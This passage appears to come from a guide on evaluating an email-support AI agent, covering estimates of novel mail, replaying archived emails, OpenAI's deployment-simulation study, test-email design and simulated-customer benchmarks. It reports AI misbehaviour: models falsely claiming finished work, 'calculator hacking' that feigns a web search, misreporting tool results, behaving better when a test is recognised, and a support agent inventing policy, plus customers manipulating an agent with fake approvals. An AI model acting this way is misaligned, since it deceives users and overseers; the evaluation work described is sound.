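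Pal and colleagues measured blind-spot mass in recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and in 275 hospital admissions, which they grouped by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. At a threshold of five, it was about 95% in both. They had divided the sensor data especially finely for this comparison, and a coarser division would have given a lower figure. They nevertheless take the agreement as evidence of a general problem in machine learning.

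Pal and colleagues also calculated these results from plain sample frequencies, although they presented the method as a Good-Turing framework. Plain frequencies give a kind with no examples a probability of zero, so at a threshold of one the estimate of what is missing would always be zero. The 95% is just the fraction of sampled items in categories with fewer than five items. They did not test the method on email.

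Their formula for accuracy is still useful, because it follows directly from the rules of probability. In terms of errors, and with a threshold of one, it becomes

total error = (1 − unseen share) × error on familiar kinds + unseen share × error on novel emails

Suppose the agent's error rate is 2% on familiar kinds of email and unknown on novel ones. Errors on familiar kinds then make up 94% × 2%, or about 1.9%, of all emails. Errors on novel emails add between 0% and 6%, so the overall error rate is between 1.9% and 7.9%, or about 56 to 236 errors a month.

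This range is wider than the interval of 0.9% to 3.9% that the shop calculated from its 8 errors because the two rest on different assumptions. If nobody used the 400 emails to build the agent, they were as new to it as next month's mail will be, so the error rate of 2% (8 in 400) is an estimate for all mail, including new kinds. If staff looked at those emails while writing the agent's instructions, the 2% may hold only for the kinds they had seen, and the wider range applies.

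The top of the wider range is probably too pessimistic for a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a count of facts seen only once to predict errors. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear exactly once, they expect the model, before any further training, to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. But birthdays are arbitrary, so knowing thousands of them doesn't help with the next one. Most novel emails are different, because the shop's written rules often settle how to answer them. The comparison fits better when the answer is an arbitrary fact that the agent hasn't been given, such as the cause of Cursor's logouts.

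### Using emails seen once as stand-ins

The shop can use the kinds of email it has seen only once to learn about the agent's error rate on novel emails. If the single email of such a kind were left out of the sample, it would count as novel, and the shop already knows whether the agent decided it correctly. So the number of kinds seen once that the agent got wrong, divided by N, estimates the share of all mail that is both novel and wrongly decided. Feldman and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N if the set of cases the agent gets wrong was fixed before anyone drew the sample.

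If the agent decided all 24 of these emails correctly, the estimate is zero, but as with the serious errors, the true figure could be higher. An agent that got 12% of novel emails wrong would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right. At 180 novel emails a month, it would get about 21 wrong, or 0.7% of all mail.

This is far below the 6% assumed possible in the previous calculation. Since none of the 24 emails had errors, all 8 errors were among the other 376. The error rate on familiar kinds is therefore 2.1%, which contributes 2.0% to the total. If that 2.0% is exact, the total error rate is between 2.0% and 2.7%, instead of anything up to 7.9%. Carefully checking 24 decisions removes most of the shop's uncertainty about novel mail, as long as next month's novel emails come from the same mix as last month's.

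The method underestimates the error if staff have tuned the agent on the past set, because an email they have written a rule for can no longer stand in for a novel one. Feldman and colleagues also construct an example in which the method overestimates the error. The system's errors depend on the sample in such a way that the estimate is about 37%, while the true error is zero.

Choosing among a few finished versions does less harm than rewriting the instructions after reading individual emails. In the bound by Feldman and colleagues, the mean squared error grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions to choose from, but such rewriting makes that number practically unlimited.

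Results from before the repairs remain useful, though. Feldman and colleagues study systems that combine a general classifier with a list of memorised exceptions, which resemble an agent whose staff add a rule for every mistake they find. Suppose 3 of the shop's 8 errors were on kinds of email seen only once, and staff then added eight rules that each fixed one kind and changed nothing else. A rerun on the same 400 emails would show no errors, but the repaired agent would still make the original agent's mistakes on new kinds of email. Based on the first run, these mistakes would affect about 3/400, or 0.75%, of the mail. Real changes to an agent's instructions often affect other emails too, so this figure is approximate, but it is still better evidence than the error-free rerun.

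### How the grouping changes the answer

All these figures depend on how staff sort the emails. If they treat each of the 400 emails as its own kind, every kind appears once and the estimated unseen share is 100%. If they put all the emails into one kind, the estimate is zero. A realistic coarse grouping of the shop's mail might leave 10 kinds seen once, which gives a forecast of 75 novel emails a month. A realistic fine grouping might leave 70, which gives a forecast of 525. The shop's own grouping gives 180.

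Pal and colleagues saw this effect in a public dataset of recordings from body-worn sensors. They first used 14 categories based on activity, then added the sensor's tilt to make 44, and finally the intensity of movement to make 78. The blind-spot mass rose as they refined the categories, although the recordings stayed the same.

Under the shop's definition, a detail such as a customer's house move justifies a separate kind only if it changes the right decision or the reasons for it. Staff should settle the grouping before they see the agent's results, and two people can sort the same emails separately to show how much the estimate depends on who sorts them. Colombi and colleagues describe how laboratory errors in genetic sequencing create rare species that don't exist, and careless sorting can likewise create false kinds of email. Misfiling eight emails, each under a different new label,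 would raise the shop's estimate from 6% to 8%.

The estimated share of mail that is both of a new kind and handled wrongly by the agent depends much less on how emails are grouped. A finer grouping produces more kinds seen only once, and some of the agent's 8 errors may then fall among them. But even if all 8 did, the estimate would be 8/400, or 2%. This makes it the better number to compare when two people disagree about whether the unseen share is 3% or 17%.

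Staff can also make the estimate without sorting emails into separate groups. For each email, they ask whether the right decision on any of the other 399 would have settled it. The fraction of emails with no such precedent is an estimate of the fraction of new mail that will have none. An email about returning a gift after the deadline could have precedents among both gift returns and late returns without belonging to either group. Feldman and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out method works for any definition of a precedent, as long as the evaluator fixes the definition beforehand. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) extends the result to items that resemble something seen exactly once, or any other fixed number of times, and shows that overlaps between groups increase the worst-case error by at most a constant factor.

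Maurer's version measures the distance between items and counts those that lie farther than a chosen distance r from all the others. For emails, the distance could come from software that converts text into lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. This avoids manual sorting, but the evaluator has to choose r, and the unseen share rises as r gets smaller. Two emails can also have almost the same wording but need opposite decisions, for example if one customer writes on the last day for returns and the other a day later. Maurer's general guarantee is also weak, since it allows an error of 39 percentage points at 95% confidence with 400 emails.

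### When next month's mail is different

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that past and future emails are independent random draws from the same mix of kinds. Emails about the same incident are not independent, and they can make the estimate too low, because a website fault that six customers wrote about counts as a kind seen six times instead of once. Staff can correct for this by counting incidents instead of emails. They divide the number of kinds that came from only one incident by the total number of incidents, which estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind.

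A change in the mix of emails is harder to correct for. Suppose the shop launches a coffee machine and receives 600 extra emails in the first month, 400 of them about matters missing from the past set. With the usual 180, that makes 580 novel emails out of 3,600, or 16%. Nobody could have predicted this from the 400 emails in the past set. Pal and colleagues therefore recommend measuring coverage before deploying a system and watching for changes in the data afterwards. Even if a test correctly finds no change, the system may still be handling many rare cases that nobody has checked.

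If the 400 emails cover a long enough period, their order can show whether the mix has already been changing. Staff go through them by date and mark each email that was the first of its kind when it arrived. Maurer analyses an estimate of this type that uses only the most recent items. If the mix is stable and 12 kinds appear twice in the set, about 7 of the last 100 emails should be marked. That is slightly more than 6% because fewer emails came before those 100 than will come before the next one. If staff mark 15 of the last 100, the mix has probably changed, and the 6% is too low.

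This check can detect only changes that have already reached the inbox. Before a launch, the shop can look up how many emails the previous launch brought and how many of those were of new kinds. Outages are unplanned, and the first emails about one may arrive before anyone at the shop knows the cause.

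## Replaying past emails through the agent

Staff have checked only 400 of the emails in the shop's archive, which received 9,000 in the last three months alone. They can run the agent on all 9,000 overnight and record what it would have done. If a kind of email makes up one in 1,000, about nine examples should turn up in the 9,000, while a random 400 would probably contain none. The difficult part is showing the agent exactly what the shop knew when each email arrived.

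### How a replay works

Staff start by choosing a period and taking either every email from it or a random sample. The period should be recent, so that the products and rules resemble today's. It should also exclude any emails that staff read while writing the agent's instructions.

Staff then cut each thread just before the shop's first reply. In the blender case, suppose someone at the shop asked for a photo of the cracked jug, the customer sent one, and the shop paid the refund. The agent gets only the customer's first email. Staff can test the refund decision in a separate run that starts with every message up to and including the photo.

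Next, they restore the customer's records and the shop's rules as they were at that moment. The agent also needs the date of the original email. The blender had arrived six days before the customer wrote, but if the replay takes place three months later and the agent is given the current date, it will refuse the refund because the 30-day period has passed.

Before the run, staff disable every tool that changes anything. The agent can still look up the restored records, but a refund request only goes into a log, and the tool returns a fake confirmation so the agent can continue. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which describes a replay method for tool-using agents, also recommends resetting the simulated records between attempts. Otherwise, the refund from the first run on the blender email would already be on the account when the second run starts.

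Finally, staff compare the agent's decisions with their own earlier ones, ignoring differences in wording. Suppose the two differ on 540 of the 9,000 emails. Reading those at two minutes each takes 18 hours, compared with 300 hours for the whole set. Some of the differences will be mistakes by staff. The agent and the staff may also have misread the same rule, so staff should check a random sample of the 8,460 emails on which the decisions matched. If they check 300 and find no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate in that group is 1%, or about 85 emails over the three months.

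A replay can also show which step of the agent's work went wrong. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 309 past questions to diagnose a customer-service agent. The agent's search found the right help article in its top 50 results 97% of the time, but the ranking program put it first only 56% of the time. Switching to a different language model changed the final accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the team improved the ranking. On 200 held-out sessions, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 88.5%, a gain of four sessions. After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of a sample of live sessions correct. The overall test accuracy was therefore close to the live accuracy, although 200 sessions are too few to contain many rare kinds of question.

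### Information from after the email arrived

*TEMPO* (2026) requires that forecasting models tested on past events have no access to anything later than the date in question. A replay needs the same restriction. Cutting the thread off after the email being replayed removes the most obvious leak, but the answer may also appear in a tag such as "refund approved", in a note on the account or in the order's current status.

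Help pages written after an incident distort a replay most when the shop is testing how the agent handles novel emails. Suppose a website fault in May charged some customers twice, and the shop published an explanation a week later. If the shop replays the May emails with June's help pages, the agent will correctly explain the fault to the first customer who reported it, even though nobody at the shop knew the cause then. Replaying Cursor's logout emails with the company's later explanation in the knowledge base would have been just as misleading.

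The model's training text can leak later information too. It probably doesn't include the shop's private emails, but it may well include news reports of a product recall or a postal strike. Evaluators usually check for this by comparing a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison is uninformative for forecasting questions. Four leading models failed the check even though every question was settled after their training data ended, so they could not have memorised the answers. Training data legitimately gives models more information about the period close to that date, and the comparison can't distinguish this from leakage. Zhang and Stadie use a matched set of clean questions as a control. A rough equivalent for the shop would be to compare emails about publicised events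 with emails about similar faults that never became public.

### Changed records and missing mail

Many databases keep only the latest version of a record. If a customer has moved since writing, the old address may be gone. The shop may also have no copy of last spring's delivery rules. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which builds tests from coding agents' logs, deals with a similar problem, because the logs contain the results of an agent's tool calls but not the whole environment in which it worked. The method repeats the original calls in a restored environment and scores each result from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the recorded one. Low scores show which parts of the environment need repair.

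The shop's staff looked up orders on a screen, so there may be no recorded tool calls to repeat. But their replies often mention a delivery date or refund amount, which the shop can check against the restored records. It should look at individual mismatches as well as the average, because a delivery date off by one day can make a valid return look late.

If the shop has used an earlier agent, it can feed the tool results recorded from that agent to the new one. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends this for comparing models, since a replay against live systems gives different results when the world has changed. But if the new agent looks up something the old one never did, such as the customer's previous orders, there is no recorded result to return. By default, *NovaFabric* (2026), a tool for recording and replaying agents, ends the run at that point and logs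 the divergence.

Stopping a run is safer than letting the agent continue with invented data, but it leaves that email without a result. Suppose 40 of the shop's 400 runs stop early and the other 360 contain no serious error. If staff drop the 40, they lose the emails on which the new agent works differently from the old one, which are the most likely to reveal new mistakes. They should restore the missing records and run these emails again, or report them as undecided.

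The archive may also be missing whole emails. A spam filter deletes some, and staff may have forwarded the hardest cases to a manager whose inbox is not in the archive. If 1% of the mail is missing, the replay leaves out 30 emails a month, and the error rate measured on the other 99% may not apply to them.

### When the agent replies differently

Suppose the shop refunded the blender at once, and the customer replied with a thank-you. In the replay, the agent asks for a photo instead. The thank-you no longer makes sense, and the archive can't show whether the customer would have sent a photo, become angry or given up. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which is about debugging groups of cooperating agents, explains that a replay reconstructs the recorded run only until someone changes it, and everything after that is new.

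To continue the conversation, the shop would need to know how customers react to an agent that behaves differently from its staff. *ConvApparel* (2026) studies this question in simulated customers, language models that play the customer in a test conversation.

Without a simulated customer, staff can test each message in a thread as a separate decision, giving the agent the real history up to that point. A thread with three customer messages provides three decisions, although they are not independent. This method can hide how errors build up. By the third message, the agent is working with information that a careful human collected. If the agent would have closed the case too early, that counts as one mistake, and the next test still uses the real history. An agent that is right on 95% of such decisions would get all three right in only about 86% of threads, even if one mistake never led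 to another.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which tested whether replays can forecast how a new model will behave with real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, spanning four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4).

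The team picked user messages at random from conversations with an older model and deleted everything after each one. The newer model then wrote the next reply. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The team used the share of replies with each behaviour as its forecast. Once the newer model was in use, the team measured the real rates with the same grader.

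OpenAI's usual safety test uses difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the replay on nine types of harmful content across three model changes. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the six cases the difficult prompts missed involved extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the test predicted neither a rise nor a fall. Across all 27 cases, the replay was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16.

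For GPT-5.4, the replay's forecasts were no better on average than simply assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was closer for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that were more stable. A company can't use this pattern to choose the better method for each behaviour, because before release it doesn't know which ones will change.

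According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast of 11.0, too low by a factor of about 3.

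The same behaviour, calculator hacking, is also the best evidence that a replay can find problems nobody thought to test for. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had no test for it. When the team later simulated that model's release, an automated search through the replies found the problem, so a replay beforehand would have revealed it. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. A search can also find a problem even when the forecast of its rate is inaccurate, because it needs only a few clear examples.

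Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made after its release. The team registered a set in March 2026, improved the replay method after the model came out, and registered new forecasts in April before looking at the real rates. They later corrected two mistakes in their comparison figures. None of the three versions of the analysis showed a statistically significant gain over assuming unchanged rates. The replay estimated exact rates more closely than difficult prompts did for 6 of 9 types of content, but this result is also tentative because the team made the final corrections after seeing the results.

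Replays are also harder for a model to distinguish from real use than artificial tests are, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For the traditional evaluations, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### Separating a faulty test from a change in traffic

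A replay forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real one, or because users start writing about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these errors with an extra replay. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use and compared the results with its real behaviour. The model and the traffic were the same, so any difference came from the environment. They then compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations to measure the error from changing traffic, since only the traffic differed between the two replays.

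Differences between the test environment and real use caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause, a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users.

The shop can run the same check once its agent is live. Staff replay last week's emails and compare the results with what the agent did. Some differences will come from randomness in the model's output, and replaying the same emails twice shows how many to expect. If there are clearly more than that, the restored records or rules are probably wrong, and the shop should fix them before trusting a replay of a new version.

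OpenAI's small traffic error may not carry over to the shop. ChatGPT has a large and varied audience, and the four models all served it within an eight-month period. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work if a model's abilities changed suddenly. The shop's mail can change much faster than ChatGPT's traffic did. The coffee machine launch, for example, raised the share of novel emails from 6% to 16%. Better replay software wouldn't help with those emails, because the archive doesn't contain them.

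The team also excluded some real traffic, including business accounts, temporary chats and every conversation with an attached file. If the shop's replay excluded emails with attachments, it would leave out most of the emails on which the agent decides whether to pay a refund, because customers with damaged goods have to send a photo.

### Simulating tools

During a replay, an agent may make a tool call that has no result in the records. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding-agent sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model saw one real and one simulated continuation of each session and tried to pick the real one. Initially, it mistook the simulation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the team gave the simulating model the record of the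 original session, the code files as they were at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services.

The test measured whether the simulation looked real, and the team had revised the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against a judge of the same type. But in a further check, replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with the same model gave rates of bad behaviour close to the real ones. OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast based on replays of internal coding sessions.

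Simulated records can look realistic and still change the right decision. If an order was delivered 32 days ago but the simulator generates a delivery date of 28 days ago, the agent should grant a refund that it should have refused under the real date. The shop should therefore use real records wherever it has them. Simulated records are more useful for testing whether the agent follows the rules, with the simulated facts determining the right answer.

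### Borrowing someone else's conversations

A company with almost no history might replay conversations from elsewhere. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

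*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely related to tool use, such as misreporting what a tool returned. WildChat contains few conversations of that type. About two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

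These averages are encouraging for behaviour that is wrong at any company, such as lying about a completed task. They are weak evidence about refund decisions, which depend on the shop's own rules. Another shop's emails can supply realistic questions, but the customers aren't in this shop's records, and the original replies follow the other shop's policy, so staff would have to decide each case again under their own rules. Those emails also don't show how often each kind will arrive at this shop, so the unseen share must still be estimated from the shop's own sample.

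### Failures too rare for a replay

Replaying more conversations finds rarer failures, but only up to a point. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

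The shop receives 36,000 emails a year. If the agent makes a serious error on one email in 10,000, a replay of the whole year would probably contain three or four cases. If the error occurs on one email in 100,000, there is a 70% chance the replay contains none. Even when a failure occurs, someone or something has to recognise it among 36,000 decisions. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling conversations that are more likely to cause failures and correcting for the bias, but this doesn't help if a new feature causes failures that no old conversation could trigger.

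### Do better test scores mean happier customers?

At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues checked whether better scores before release led to better results with customers. They compared 11 versions of the card-delivery agent, V0 to V10. For each version, they plotted the change from V0 in average failure rate on offline tests against the change in customer satisfaction score. The two best versions, V8 and V10, failed 20 to 25 percentage points less often than V0 and raised satisfaction by about 37 points. V6 barely improved on the tests, and satisfaction hardly changed.

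The paper calls the correlation strong but gives no coefficient, and it doesn't report how many customers used each version. The offline scores came from five automated graders, which the team built with sets of 888, 816, 246, 90 and 90 labelled conversations. The team kept 30% of each set for the final test, which left only 27 conversations from each of the two smallest. On one of these tests, the grader got 24 right (88.9%), while always choosing the more common answer would have got 21 right.

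A correlation is also likely because later versions gained tools that V0 lacked, and such large improvements should raise both scores. The team also used the offline results to reject unpromising versions, so there is no evidence of how those versions would have done with customers.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a later Nubank study, compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four card-delivery versions, using the same graders for both. Failure scores from the real and simulated conversations had a correlation of 0.74. The simulation identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. With only four versions, a random ranking would come at least this close one time in six.

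Even a perfect correlation across versions would not validate the agent on rare cases. When Nubank replaced the card-delivery agent with a broader one, Alcobaça and colleagues measured a 36.7-point rise in satisfaction, with a margin of error of about 3.9 points, from a sample of about 2,000. A mistake that affects one customer in 1,000 would reach about two people in that sample. The score is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, so if both people went from recommending it to not recommending it, the score would fall by 0.2 points. That drop would be too small to detect, even if the mistake had exposed both customers' private data.

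Rare failures also barely change the offline average. If the agent invents a policy on one email in 1,000, its failure rate rises by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and only if a grader checks for invented policies. Nubank's five graders checked, for example, whether the agent had collected a delivery address and whether its replies were concise.

Some serious errors even please customers at first. Jake Moffatt had no reason to complain about Air Canada's chatbot until the airline refused the refund, and he might well have rated the chat a success in a satisfaction survey straight afterwards.

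## Writing and simulating cases the history lacks

A replay covers only cases that customers have already written about. Staff have to invent emails for any others. An adversarial test set is a collection of cases written to make an agent fail.

For each invented case, staff write the email, create the customer's records, set the date, and write down in advance what the agent should and must not do. The records matter because an agent can write a good reply even when it has taken a wrong action. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a run in which the agent's reply, choice of tools and order of steps all passed, although it had put a $15.50 purchase through twice. Only a check of the customer's loyalty points, which stood at 310 instead of 155, revealed the second purchase.

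### Five sources of test emails

The shop's own rules are the easiest place to start, because staff can list the conditions in them and combine those conditions into test emails. One might read: "I got this mixer as a present, my aunt paid with a voucher, and it's been six weeks. Can I still return it?" Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen emails can include every combination of any two facts, and 12 can include every combination of any three. Staff will need slightly more emails in practice because some combinations are impossible, such as damaged goods in a parcel that hasn't arrived. The emails could still miss a mistake that happens only when four particular facts occur together.

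Staff can also take an email that the agent handles correctly and change one fact. The agent should give a refund for "My blender came 29 days ago with a cracked jug, photo attached", but not if the customer writes 31 days, because the rule allows 30. Other changes, such as adding that the customer is a nurse, should make no difference. Staff can check these without knowing the right decision, because if the two versions get different decisions, one must be wrong. They should run both versions several times, because the model's answers also vary by chance.

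In a third type of case, the customer's account and the shop's records disagree, or a record is missing. For example, a customer writes, "I sent the toaster back three weeks ago and still haven't had my money," but the shop has no record of a return. The agent should ask for proof of postage or hand the email over to a person. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes a similar failure in a simulated airline. The agent correctly refused to cancel a booking when the customer couldn't prove they had insurance, but cancelled it when the customer instead supplied an insurance confirmation number, even though the airline's record showed no insurance.

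Some requests aren't covered by any rule: "Our school is holding a bake sale. Could we borrow four mixers for the weekend?" The shop has no lending policy, so the agent should hand this request to a person. If it explains the terms of a loan, it has invented a rule, as Cursor's support agent did.

The last source is people who try to manipulate the agent. A customer might claim that a manager has already approved a refund larger than the order and that the agent only needs to process it. Others might apply pressure, pose as someone else or write instructions to the software. Banerjee and colleagues count a forbidden action as a failure even if the tool blocks it. The shop could sensibly do the same, because the attempt shows that the email manipulated the agent.

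### How people used to search for confident errors

Researchers were looking for unknown unknowns, the confident errors nobody had thought to test for, long before language models could write convincing emails. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) describes *Beat the Machine*, a game in which participants tried examples they expected the classifier to get wrong and earned money for each confident mistake. Participants had to work out their own ways of searching. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that the mistakes people found tended to follow patterns.

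Lakkaraju and colleagues built a search around those patterns. They took items that a classifier had labelled with more than 65% confidence and grouped them by similar features and confidence. Their program first had a person check one item from each group. It then favored groups where checks had found many errors, while still returning to groups with few checks. It also accounted for each check leaving one item fewer to find. In total, the person checked 20% of the items.

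The team tried this on film-review sentences, sentences labelled as opinion or fact, Amazon reviews, and pictures of cats and dogs. They created blind spots by removing certain examples from the training data or, for Amazon, by training on electronics reviews and testing on book reviews. On all four datasets, their grouping concentrated the errors in fewer groups than random grouping did. Their rule for choosing groups did best on three of the four and was a close second on the Amazon reviews. In the picture test, which recreated the classifier that labels white dogs as cats, the search soon concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and spent little time on white cats, which the classifier already classified correctly.

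The method works only if errors cluster in groups that the available features can separate. Otherwise, it can do no better than picking items at random. The shop could use it on archived mail by checking a few emails from each group, then reading more from the groups with mistakes, but it would find only mistakes on emails that already exist.

Bennette and colleagues raised another objection. A classifier that is 70% confident should be wrong 30% of the time, so a search among such items will find plenty of errors even if it picks them at random. They divide the number of errors found by the number expected from the confidence scores. If 100 items each have a confidence of 90%, a search that finds 20 errors instead of the expected 10 scores 2. A support agent usually gives no confidence score, but the shop can use the agent's error rate on ordinary mail instead. That rate is 2%, so if reading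 100 emails from suspicious groups turns up two errors, the search has done no better than a random sample.

### What changed when language models began writing tests

*Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) describes an early experiment that compared people and a language model as writers of new examples. Each writer was shown a confident error, proposed a theory of why it had happened, and wrote new examples that fitted the theory. The writer then guessed at a different weakness and wrote examples for that too.

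The team used the examples to retrain two smaller models on three classification tasks. Retraining on examples from GPT-3.5 reduced confident errors by 22.37% on average, compared with 15.78% for examples written by people, and the GPT-3.5 examples cost less than a tenth as much. People did better on some tasks familiar to them. The experiment measured how much retraining helped, which is only indirect evidence that the examples exposed unknown weaknesses.

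Language models now also write the customer, the records and the tools' responses. For *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* by Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), the communications company Dialpad used language models to extract 858 recurring procedures from about 350,000 real support transcripts. Automated checks cut these to 130, and human experts kept 80. A model then used those procedures to write 1,800 scenarios, each with a customer who had a given personality, such as frustrated or vague. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) turned public complaints on X into 14,373 candidate cases and selected 2,500 by hand.

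Writing cases now takes little effort, and people spend their time deciding which ones to keep. That selection can remove the most useful cases. Laskar and colleagues kept 500 of their 1,800 scenarios, and GPT-5.5 had produced a successful conversation in every one they kept. This filter helps ensure that a benchmark's tasks are solvable, but an adversarial test set needs cases that good models fail. When a strong model fails a scenario, a person has to read it to find out whether the agent or the scenario is at fault.

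### Simulated customers and the design of τ-bench

If the agent responds to an invented email by asking for a photo, someone has to reply as the customer. A simulated customer can do this thousands of times overnight.

Most support benchmarks use the same setup as *τ-bench*, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how its tasks are run and scored. The simulated customer gets a private instruction describing what it wants. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's replies include any information the customer needed. The agent passes only if it meets both conditions.

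For the blender, the simulated customer's instruction might be: "Your blender arrived with a cracked jug. You want a refund. You have a photo but will send it only if asked." The correct final state contains one refund for the price of the order. The simulated customer should see only the agent's messages, as in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, because a real customer can't see which records the agent has looked up.

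A test reveals much more about an agent when the simulated customer holds back some of the facts at first. In a study by Ng and colleagues, simulated customers revealed their complaints gradually, and the researchers recorded when each agent first offered compensation. Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when customers had revealed less than a fifth of the relevant information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro waited longer but still made its first offer within two replies in 79% of conversations. When the agents received the whole story at the start, they did better on all three of the study's measures, which covered treatment of the customer, the process and the outcome. Testing the shop's agent on long, complete invented emails would therefore make it look better than it is.

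### Steering conversations towards failures

Running the same task repeatedly mostly produces the same conversation, because simulated customers tend to give cooperative, predictable answers. Nakash and colleagues save the full state of each conversation, including the database, before every customer message. A language model then picks the customer message where a different answer would change the agent's behaviour most and writes three alternatives that still fit the customer's goal. The program chooses the alternative least similar to the original message and resumes the conversation from the state saved at that point.

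They compared this with ordinary repetition on airline, retail and telecom tasks from the *τ-bench* family, running 12 conversations per task each way. Twelve complete conversations produced 13.6 failures per 100,000 tokens of agent-generated text, while eight complete conversations plus four branches produced 16.2, or 19% more. The number of tasks with at least one failure rose only from 78 to 81. The method is therefore mainly a way to save money, since a branch reuses the opening messages instead of generating them again. Branching without steering the customer's answer revealed failures in only 75 tasks, fewer than ordinary repetition.

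Errors by the simulated customer may have caused some of these failures. In a later check of the airline conversations, a language model judged that about 25% of the steered customer messages had missed the purpose of the task, compared with 28% of the ordinary ones. If a simulated customer asks for the wrong flight and the agent books it, the database will be wrong even though the agent followed the request. The shop should read the failed conversations before counting them against the agent.

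### Results from two late-2026 support benchmarks

In December 2026, Banerjee and colleagues published results for 16 systems on 555 business tasks. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed 83.6%, and the two worst tied at 64.3%. Customer support was the hardest of the nine areas, with an average of 56.4%. Muse Glimmer 30B did best on the 125 support tasks, completing 68%, but ranked 12th overall, so a high general score is a poor guide to which agent will handle support best.

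Most failures came from required work that the agent left undone or did wrongly, rather than from breaking a prohibition. On the 165 tasks that included something the agent must not do, such as changing a record the customer hadn't mentioned, the systems respected every prohibition in 91.2% of runs but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%. Results also varied from run to run. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three rounds but passed only 78.2% of the tasks all three times.

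GPT-5.4 did best of the 17 models on the benchmark by Laskar and colleagues, passing between 33.8% and 58.6% of the scenarios depending on which of five language models graded the conversations. It passed 90.6% under a simpler check, which mainly confirmed that the agent had used the required tools and finished the conversation. The graders' pass rates are far below Claude Fable 5's scores on *J-tau*, but the models and subjects differ, so the gap doesn't show which benchmark is right. No such score predicts how often an agent will fail on the shop's mail.

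### Simulated customers compared with real people

Two teams replaced the simulated customers with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 *τ-bench* tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, which used GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers made the tasks easier for the agent than people did.

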